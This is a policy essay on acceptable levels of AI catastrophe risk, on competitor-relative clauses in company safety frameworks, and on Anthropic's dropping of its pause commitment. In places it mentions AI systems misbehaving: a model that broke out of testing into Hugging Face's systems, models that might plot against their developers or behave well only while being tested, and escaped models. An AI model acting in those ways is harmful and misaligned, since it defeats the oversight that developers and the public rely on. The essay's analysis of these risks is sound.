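A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people equals 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so AI would have to prevent every death in the world for more than thirteen years to offset that. It might do so if it ended disease and ageing. This comparison excludes people who would be born later. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, and they would gain little from slightly earlier cures.

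But delaying AI would usually postpone the cures rather than prevent them. Even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death, a two-year delay would lead to at most 120 million deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points, which is Carlsmith's threshold of 0.75 points a year. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". If he is right, the medical benefits are a poor reason to hurry, though still a reason to build AI eventually. Amodei himself now argues for slowing down.

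The people who would benefit most from advanced AI also have the least to lose. An eighty-year-old with incurable cancer might sensibly accept a 10% chance of death for a cure. A healthy child would be foolish to accept the same risk, but extinction would kill them both. An average over the whole population doesn't show this difference.

### If one company stops

Hubinger's estimate is for AI as a whole, while HSE applies its limits to particular activities and sites, so it's not fair to attribute all of the estimated risk to Anthropic. If five developers contributed equally, each would be responsible for a risk of about 0.2% a year, which is still 21 times the upper limit.

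A more serious objection is that most of the danger would remain if one company stopped. Closing a chemical plant eliminates the risk of explosions there, but when an AI developer closes, its rivals go on building much the same systems. The relevant number for a single company is therefore its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what would exist without it.

Even so, a developer could exceed the limit by adding only a little risk. Suppose the risk over ten years is 10% with Anthropic and 9.9% without it. The difference of 0.1 points is 1 in 10,000 a year, exactly the limit. So anyone who accepts Hubinger's total and HSE's limit can defend a developer only if it reduces the total risk or adds no more than about a hundredth of it.

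In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic's theory was that it could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company did not exist. If it did, its marginal risk would be negative and so within the limit. This defence is coherent, but nobody can measure the overall risk to within one percentage point, let alone a tenth of one, so a company could not show that it met the limit.

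The objection is much weaker against a judgment of the whole industry, since a government can stop every developer in its territory. By the insiders' estimates, the combined risk is far above anything governments allow elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues also warn against using the risk from rival systems as a baseline. If each company may add a little to the risk the others have already created, the total can keep rising without any company breaking the rule.

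### Amodei's reply about dice

In the November essay, Amodei also says he thinks the size of the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the usual way of treating these numbers as a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that some people imagine building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". Nobody can eliminate the dangers, he writes, but with the right choices "we can make them very small". In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he had called the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling.

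He is right that the risk isn't fixed, but an estimate can allow for that. Car insurers know that crashes depend on how people drive, and they still estimate how often a 19-year-old in a fast car is likely to crash. Hubinger presumably allowed for how careful he expects developers to be in his 10% estimate. If they are more careful than he expects, the estimate should fall.

Aircraft also become safer when people build them carefully, and a limit on their risk is useful because manufacturers can use it to decide how careful to be. If AI developers could not change the odds of catastrophe, a limit would only help people decide whether to take the risk. Since developers can change the odds, they can also use a limit to judge when they have done enough. Amodei's argument is therefore a poor answer to someone who wants an absolute standard, although it is a good answer to fatalism.

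In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts his conclusion without arguing for it. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei believes that excellent operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz grants that carelessness could make things much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks that even the best practice Anthropic hopes others will copy is "woefully inadequate". He also thinks Amodei has to take this position because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy.

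That last point is a little unfair, since people sometimes have good reasons for beliefs that also suit them. The objection about evidence is stronger. Careful work has made many technologies safe, but usually after a long series of accidents that the engineers survived and studied. Amodei can cite better tests and better tools for looking inside models, but no example of a superintelligence that was built safely.

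Amodei also writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a very low bar, because people can be likely to do something badly even when it is possible to do it safely, as with driving across a city at 150 kilometres an hour. Amodei does not control all the choices he lists. A less careful company could cause the catastrophe even if Anthropic did everything right, so "we" has to include OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developers.

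Amodei could make his claim much easier to judge by saying how small "very small" is. If he means 1 in 10,000 a year, which would be lenient by the standards of other industries, then the head of alignment science at his own company thinks AI developers currently exceed that limit by a factor of at least 100.

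## How standards slip when developers are judged only against each other

When developers become less safe, a fixed limit on risk, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, stays the same, but the standard set by a ranking falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safest developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the next safest has 8%, and that some years later the figures are 10% and 15%. The safest developer is now twice as dangerous, but its lead has grown from three percentage points to five, so someone who only compares the two will think better of it than before.

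The marine biologist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem among fisheries scientists in a 1995 essay, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". He argued that each generation treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation starts work when there are fewer fish, and treats those smaller stocks as normal. Over several generations, scientists can come to accept a loss that none of them would have accepted all at once. Pauly thought they should treat old anecdotes as data. One of his came from a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark.

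Frontier AI is too young to have had generations of scientists, but its baseline can move much faster because new models arrive every few months. The fisheries scientists Pauly described did not notice that their baseline had moved, whereas several AI companies have said in their safety frameworks that they may move theirs when a competitor does.

### What the companies reserved the right to do

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied these announcements in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in London. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to the risk their models add to that already posed by competitors' models.

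Six is a slightly generous count, because two of the cases are less clear than the other four. Microsoft compared its models with other available tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search, a comparison that may not include rival models.

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, with more conditions. It would have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements,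 judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause relaxes a strict general rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which the company undertakes not to release a model with dangerous abilities until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately singled out the new clause.

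There is a respectable argument for such clauses. Suppose a rival has released a model that anyone can download and that will explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If another company's equally capable model refuses, a terrorist can use the first one. The refusals then protect nobody, but still cost money and get in the way of legitimate biologists. Williams and colleagues accept that this seems reasonable on its face, but they object that a company can seldom know it is in that situation.

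### Three judgments a company would have to get right

To rely on the argument, a company must establish that its rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that copying them would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues found nothing in the frameworks about how companies would establish any of this.

Companies have trouble judging whether a model needs stronger safeguards, even when the model is their own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards while it was still working out whether the model needed them, even though it had full access to the model. Judging a rival's model is harder, because a company might know only what the rival has published, and the rival has reasons to exaggerate what its model can do.

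Judging safeguards is no easier. A company may keep some safeguards secret for security reasons, and others do not show in a model's behaviour. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to be good at measuring anyone else's.

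Whether copying the rival would add to the total risk depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, the total risk stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely to hold, because two models often have different strengths. An attacker may also use the most famous chatbot regardless of what its rivals allow.

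A large company that copies a smaller rival's lapse can't reasonably call the added risk small, because the number of accidents grows with the number of users. If a rival with 10 million users stops trying to prevent its chatbot from encouraging suicide, and a company with 500 million users follows, the number of people exposed rises from 10 million to 510 million, assuming no overlap.

Loss of control is the hardest case for the clauses, because the dangers from separate systems add up, as they did for Carlsmith's two countries. If ten developers each have a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Each developer can truthfully claim to have added only 0.9 percentage points to the 8.6% risk from the other nine. The real total might be lower if the models share flaws and tend to fail in the same circumstances,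 or higher because, as Williams and colleagues point out, several escaped models could make one another more dangerous.

A company's mistake about a rival can also cause a real drop in safeguards. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival has dropped its safeguards. There is a 41% chance that at least one makes this mistake. If one does, it lowers its own safeguards in response, and the other four can then correctly report that a competitor has weakened its safeguards.

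### Two ways for standards to fall

Williams and colleagues think that comparison with competitors could erode safety standards even if every company judged perfectly. This could happen suddenly, if a single company abandons its safeguards and the rest follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. The least responsible developer then sets the standard for everybody.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far standards can slip but does not stop them from slipping. If five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 4.9%. If one of them rises to 5%, the total becomes 8.7%. If the other four then relax to 4%, each is still safer than the company that moved first, but the total rises to 19.3%, and the four have together added more danger than the first company did. A company that took OpenAI's other condition, about overall risk,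 seriously would not follow, though much depends on how it interprets "meaningfully".

The other way is a gradual rise in risk, which Koessler and colleagues also warned about and which is much closer to what Pauly described. If companies let a 1% risk rise by 10% ten times, it becomes about 2.6% (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), although nobody approved a single rise of more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

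The companies also have a commercial reason to worry about this. A developer that recognised a danger, guarded against it and then dropped its safeguards because a competitor had could hardly argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each employer can point out that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold all five liable, because otherwise a victim of five careless employers would have a weaker claim than a victim of one.

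Meta's framework of February 2025 has the problem those courts are trying to avoid. It rates a model's risk as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, this means a model no longer counts as critical once a second company has one that could help someone carry out the same attack, because the attack doesn't depend on either model alone. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the definition in practice.

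### The clauses as they stand now

Anthropic has changed its approach most. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. In October 2024 it widened this exception to the clause that Williams and colleagues describe. Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, dropped that clause and the commitment to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI explained that the old policy began with demanding safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals fell short, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will raise in certain circumstances.

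Those circumstances are in an appendix, which is nearly the same in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as long as necessary, unless it loses its lead.
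- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" is a high bar, meaning roughly that AI could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI research by AI has doubled the speed of progress. Below that bar, only the third promise applies. Above it, neither promise to delay covers the situation that most worries people, a close race in which one competitor is careless, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and its competitors would not all have strong safeguards. The old clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards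 if a rival was careless, while the new appendix can release it from a promise to raise them in the same situation.

Anthropic has kept a few fixed standards. It promises to maintain at least its present protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do, and GovAI found that the February rewrite lowered no existing safeguard. In April, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic clarified that it may still pause in cases the appendix does not cover, though it is not required to.

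The new policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to quietly use competitors as an excuse. If it concludes that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. Normally the chief executive and one other officer decide. These rules are useful, but Anthropic defines this kind of analysis as taking account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and a large part of what its critics dispute is whether those risks are unavoidable.

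In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but the idea remains in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. The framework lists the factors the company weighs when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. One is whether similarly capable public models have few safeguards, since the company's own release would then probably add little risk. The company rightly leaves this factor out of the equivalent list for models that could automate AI research or act against their developers' wishes, because the argument works badly for loss of control. However, it may accept security against theft that matches what others apply to similar models, and it makes no exception for models that could automate AI research.

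OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025, and it is unclear whether the clause and its conditions will survive the company's next revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework because its models were reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing framework to classify the company's Astra model.

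### Whether anyone has used one

Neither Williams and colleagues nor the companies' policies describe a case in which a company lowered a safeguard under one of these clauses. Anthropic wrote in both the February and July versions of its policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, had not yet arisen. This is consistent with Anthropic never having used the old clause.

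The absence of known cases is better evidence for some companies than for others. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to tell if it uses its clause. Google DeepMind and Meta made comparison with rivals part of their ordinary assessments. If Google DeepMind judged a release acceptable partly because a rival's model was already worse, it would not have to invoke a special clause, and outsiders might never find out.

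In the best-documented recent decision, however, OpenAI tightened its safeguards after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face and after it found that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold, and required a form of monitoring that uses about 20% more computing power. This is decent evidence that a company will sacrifice training time and computing power without waiting for its competitors. But OpenAI was responding to a public failure and to a threshold in its own framework, so the episode supports fixed thresholds more than comparison.

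Anthropic came closest to using such a clause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It withdrew promises about future safeguards because it expected that rivals would not match them; it did not lower a safeguard because a particular rival had. GovAI thought this was more honest than keeping the promises and then using the escape clause, which would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. But GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports that came with it.

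### When comparison raises standards

Comparison can also push standards up. Karnofsky's point about hiring is one example, and Williams and colleagues add that a company known for safety may attract customers and partners more easily, have more say over future regulation, and be protected by its reputation when something goes wrong. Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards from its rivals uses comparison to raise standards, and GovAI hoped that other companies would make similar promises. If every developer kept such a promise, a good safeguard at one would spread to all, at least when it took little money or effort to adopt.

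Competition works best for safety that customers can see. A hospital can find out whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice and buy a different one, but it cannot find out whether the developer's next model has a 1% or a 3% chance of escaping control. It also has little commercial reason to care, since a catastrophe would hit the customers of every company alike. A company also benefits from a reputation for safety when it is even slightly ahead of its rivals. Further improvement then earns it less, and if the company in second place gets worse, the leader can do less and stay first. Anthropic's score in the AI Safety Index hardly changed between July 2025 and July 2026, which fits neither a race to the top nor a collapse, though this is limited evidence.

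A more practical defence of relative standards is that researchers can give two models the same test and see which does worse, even though they can usually only guess at the total risk from either. This is a good reason to make comparisons, but a much weaker reason to compare with competitors in particular, because a company knows far less about a rival's model than about its own previous one.

Other industries do use relative standards. European transport regulation includes a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as good overall as what already exists. A new railway signalling system, for example, must be at least as safe as the best current practice. Biosecurity offers a closer parallel to the AI companies' argument. People in the field sometimes reason that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little risk.

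Both examples support comparison only under conditions that frontier AI lacks. The transport rule requires every new railway to be at least as safe as the state of the art, so the standard cannot fall. The AI clauses instead compare a company with a competitor that has weak safeguards, and if every developer may move towards the least careful one, the standard can fall but never rise. Railways also started from a long accident record that the public had broadly accepted, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence that could serve as a baseline. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses work under strict outside regulation, so one laboratory's laxity does not loosen the rules for the others.

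The Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up to work on safety, has warned that their use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that they agree on common practices. The EU's code of practice appears to let a company compare its security with that of openly downloadable models, but does not make clear whether the company may compare its other safeguards with those of its competitors.

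### Fixed and moving baselines

A relative standard can use a baseline that stays fixed as newer models come out. Anthropic uses one in one case, when deciding whether a model can help people create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It asks whether a team without the model would have had to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists, and suggests assuming that the team would have had only the AI models of 2023. If the comparison were with today's competitors instead, a model that could replace the specialist would raise no concern as long as a rival's model could already do so.

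A fixed baseline catches gradual erosion. If each model may be 10% riskier than the last, developers can keep raising the risk by 10% without ever breaking the rule. If no model may be more than 25% riskier than the models of 2023, the third such increase breaks the rule, because three rises of 10% compound to 33%. A fixed baseline also makes a rival's behaviour irrelevant, since nothing a competitor does in 2026 can change what existed in 2023.

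A fixed baseline is still not an absolute standard. It measures how much danger developers have added since a certain date, not whether the danger at that date was acceptable. It can also go out of date. If governments got much better at detecting new viruses, a model that would have been alarming in 2023 might be tolerable, and a sensible regulator would take that into account. A company that sets its own baseline can also replace it. Anthropic's first policy was a fixed reference point, but as an employee noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company had always kept the right to revise it, including when rivals did not make similar commitments.

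It is harder to tell whether the people who judge developers have also lowered their standards, because nobody seems to have studied it, but there are some signs that they have. In 2023 Anthropic was prepared to loosen its restrictions in response to a reckless rival only in an emergency, and neither OpenAI's first framework nor Google DeepMind's had a clause about competitors. Two years later such clauses were common enough for Williams and colleagues to warn against accepting them as best practice. GovAI's reviewers at first reacted badly to the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment, but wrote that they were less concerned than others, partly because they had never thought the company likely to pause. They may well have been right, but people who expect little of a promise will not mind much when it is dropped, and will then judge the next change against the commitments that remain.

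Supporters of the most careful developer can guard against this much as Pauly suggested, by consulting an old record. They would have to make the record themselves by writing down now which actions by the company would end their support, such as releasing a model it had called unacceptably dangerous. The list is useful only if they would withdraw their support even while the company still ranked first.

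## Promises by a single company to pause

A company can put on record in advance what would make it pause. If it promised to pause whenever it could not show that its models were safe enough, and kept the promise, it would meet an absolute standard even if its rivals did not. Its supporters could then rank it above its rivals and also call its work acceptable.

### What goes into a pause commitment

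Such a promise has five parts, and a company can weaken any of them:

- The trigger is the finding that brings the promise into force. It is usually something a model can do, such as helping a person with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon.
- The required safeguard is what the company must have ready by then, for example filters that users can't easily get around, or security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model.
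- Someone has to decide whether a model has reached the trigger and whether the safeguard is good enough.
- The company has to specify what stops. Ending sales protects the public from dangerous customers, but does little about a model that the company's own staff are using to build the next one.
- Someone has the power to change the rule.

Suppose a company promises not to train any model that could replace its research staff until outside inspectors have approved its security. That promise is strong, but it becomes weak if the chief executive can exempt a model by judging that it does only 95% of the staff's work, or can dismiss the inspectors.

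### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Apart from an exception for an extreme emergency, this commitment did not depend on what rivals did, so it was an absolute standard. It also covered training, which many safety promises leave out.

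The policy grouped the required safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what more capable models would need. The promise was therefore vaguest about the models that worried people most.

The promise did some good. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it needed to meet ASL-3. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the filters exist and other companies have since built similar ones. It began using the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

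Anthropic's promise also showed early signs of loosening. After the first year, the company reviewed its own compliance and admitted several small lapses. It had finished one set of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and others were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. The revised policy of October 2024 allowed six months between tests instead of three and no longer specified the size of the margin. Anthropic said the lapses had posed minimal risk and that rushing reduced the quality of tests. Both claims are plausible, but the company still relaxed requirements it had failed to meet.

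In May 2025, the month it first had to meet ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed the standard's security requirements. ASL-3 had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the attackers it had to protect against. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. This reasoning is also respectable, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made the correction because the deadline was close or whether the convenient timing was a coincidence.

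### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic explained that three things had not gone as it had hoped.

It proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty left it with only a weak case.

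Governments had also done less than Anthropic expected, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels seemed beyond what one company could achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

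Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls the difficulty a collective action problem. The old policy aimed to reduce the absolute risk from Anthropic's models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. But society faces the combined risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while careless rivals continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

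These reasons are not equally good. Ambiguous tests are a reason for caution, and Anthropic had responded to them by applying the stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that it needed them. The difficulty of the later safeguards is a worse reason for withdrawing the promise, because a pause commitment exists for that situation. A promise to stop unless a safeguard is ready barely constrains a company that can build the safeguard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when it began to seem that it might not be able to build the later ones.

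The serious reason for the change is the collective action problem. This argument rests on the same two premises as the counterfactual defence of Anthropic, that other developers will carry on and that the world is safer with Anthropic among them. Someone who accepts both should probably approve of the change, but anyone who rejects either will see a company that moved its own limit after coming close to it.

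### What took its place

The recommendations Anthropic now makes for the whole industry still set a demanding, absolute standard. Once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, for example, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to argue that its most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, could not do so, and that its models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic thinks this standard is roughly right but says it cannot commit to meeting it alone.

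The new policy relies more on public disclosure than on prohibitions. Anthropic sets goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publicly grades itself on them. Every three to six months, it also publishes Risk Reports, which must describe the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also acknowledge when it thinks its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it believes they add little to the total risk.

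One roadmap goal shows how the system works when things go well. In February Anthropic committed to developing an internal method for getting past its own filters on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as much as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such flaws. Anthropic was moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. This achievement is useful, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and failure would not have required it to pause anything.

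GovAI thought the roadmaps and reports made Anthropic more transparent, but noted that they still depend largely on what the company chooses to report about itself. GovAI preferred honesty to commitments that Anthropic would not follow, but thought the overall effect of the changes would depend on how Anthropic carried them out and how other companies reacted.

Mowshowitz concluded more harshly that the change shows such promises cannot be relied on. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee had expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". The employee accepted that it had been easy to see the old policy that way, although Anthropic had always been free to revise it. The phrase comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards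 them. The ropes held because he had ordered the crew to ignore him if he asked to be released. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, both judge whether the company is meeting it and propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but does not need the trust's agreement.

Mowshowitz is largely right about promises that a company can rewrite alone. GovAI's point is compatible with his, because little is lost when a company drops a promise that people should never have relied on. But the people who relied on Anthropic's promise were not foolish, since Anthropic had called it a commitment. Some of them may have taken jobs there because of it.

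### Reaching the threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some changes strengthened it, such as one in April that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Others were mixed, such as a July change under which at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance, would see the complete reports. Anthropic made this change because it was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations where it has not promised to. Anthropic does not seem to have released a later version by mid-November.

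Two of the four revisions changed the trigger for automated AI research, which also determines when a model counts as "highly capable". In February the trigger was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not its researchers' productivity. By July the policy had the two tests already described, replacing the research staff or doubling the pace of progress, and the second could be met if Anthropic expected a doubling it had not yet observed. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally combine to give a ninefold improvement in a year. At double the pace they would give two such improvements, or 81-fold. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had been hard to define.

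In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how this emerged through the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. In the 26 October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On 9 November Anthropic had published a document saying that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself probably did not meet the threshold. This is consistent with the prospectus because it concerns a single model.

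The judgment was close. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished data and an unredacted version of Anthropic's August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes, as Anthropic did, that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but describes it as plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up 1.97 times, compared with the 2 that the policy requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. The decision rests largely on forecasts, and readers cannot check it because Anthropic withheld some of them, saying that they could help other developers move faster.

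The May 2025 policy had a similar threshold, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to stop unless it had adequate safeguards or could invoke its clause about competitors. Under the present policy, the same finding requires Anthropic to pursue better security, monitor its own AI development more closely and test its models more thoroughly. An outside expert must also review its Risk Reports if it redacts them heavily. Anthropic has to delay only if it is clearly ahead of everyone, or if all its closest competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe. Neither condition seems to hold, since OpenAI is roughly level and nobody can make such an argument for superintelligence. Anthropic found that the danger the 2023 policy was written for had arrived nine months after it gave up its promise to stop in response to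 that danger.

That timing doesn't show bad faith. Anthropic could have avoided the finding by waiting for firmer evidence, but it chose a definition that let it act on expectations. The prospectus may also have encouraged candour, since a company can be sued for misleading investors but is usually only criticised for misreading its own safety policy.

### When Karnofsky would pause

Karnofsky has described when he personally would want to pause. He would look for signs of malign behaviour in the models and consider what a pause would achieve politically. He does not name a fixed level of capability.

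The first of these conditions resembles an absolute standard, because a model that is plotting against its developer is dangerous regardless of what OpenAI is doing. But it reverses the burden of proof: an aviation authority grounds a new aircraft until the manufacturer shows that it is safe, whereas Karnofsky would let development continue until something looks wrong. This works if signs of danger appear in time. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, and a model that can tell when people are testing it may behave well only during the tests.

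It is also hard to say what counts as malign. If a model pursues its task so recklessly that it breaks out of a test and into a real company's systems, people will disagree about whether that is a bug or a warning of something worse. Someone who has not decided in advance how to classify such an incident will find it easy to call it a bug while racing competitors.

Karnofsky's political condition is not absolute, because it can lead to different decisions about equally dangerous models. If Anthropic finished one such model when Congress was ready to act and another when nobody was listening, Karnofsky might pause for the first and continue with the second. The advantage of this approach is that a company can probably pause alone for long only once, and it would not waste that pause when nobody would follow. The drawback is that an executive who would rather not pause can nearly always conclude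 that the political moment isn't right.

Karnofsky comes closer than Carlsmith did to saying when Anthropic should stop. But his answer describes how he would use his judgment, so the people it is meant to reassure have to trust that judgment. Publishing a list of specific behaviours that would count as malign, before anyone observes any of them, would be considerably better and would still leave him free to weigh the politics.

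### The delays of 2026

Companies delayed work in 2026, mostly without having promised to. Anthropic held back Mythos in April and OpenAI slowed the development of Astra in August, both because they feared the models' hacking ability. Later, in the autumn, Amodei and others proposed that the whole industry slow down.

OpenAI's delay is the better evidence that written promises can work, because it followed a threshold in the company's framework and stopped some training, whereas Anthropic had already trained Mythos. But both companies were reacting to a visible danger, and subtly wrong goals would be harder to notice than a model's ability to find thousands of security flaws.

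Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that the reason was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei's essay also disclosed two other delays (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

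Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February but had voluntarily paused by November. This weakens the argument that the February change proved Anthropic would never pause, and it supports the company's claim that it can be cautious without binding itself. Mowshowitz, a demanding judge on this subject, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its near-term interests, though at other times it does not.

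However, six weeks is only about a ninth of the 12-month pause that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses to represent the time needed for a safety case. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it hardly suggests that investors expected the delay to hurt the company. A pause that made the company lose its place at the frontier would be a much better test, but no company has made such a pause.

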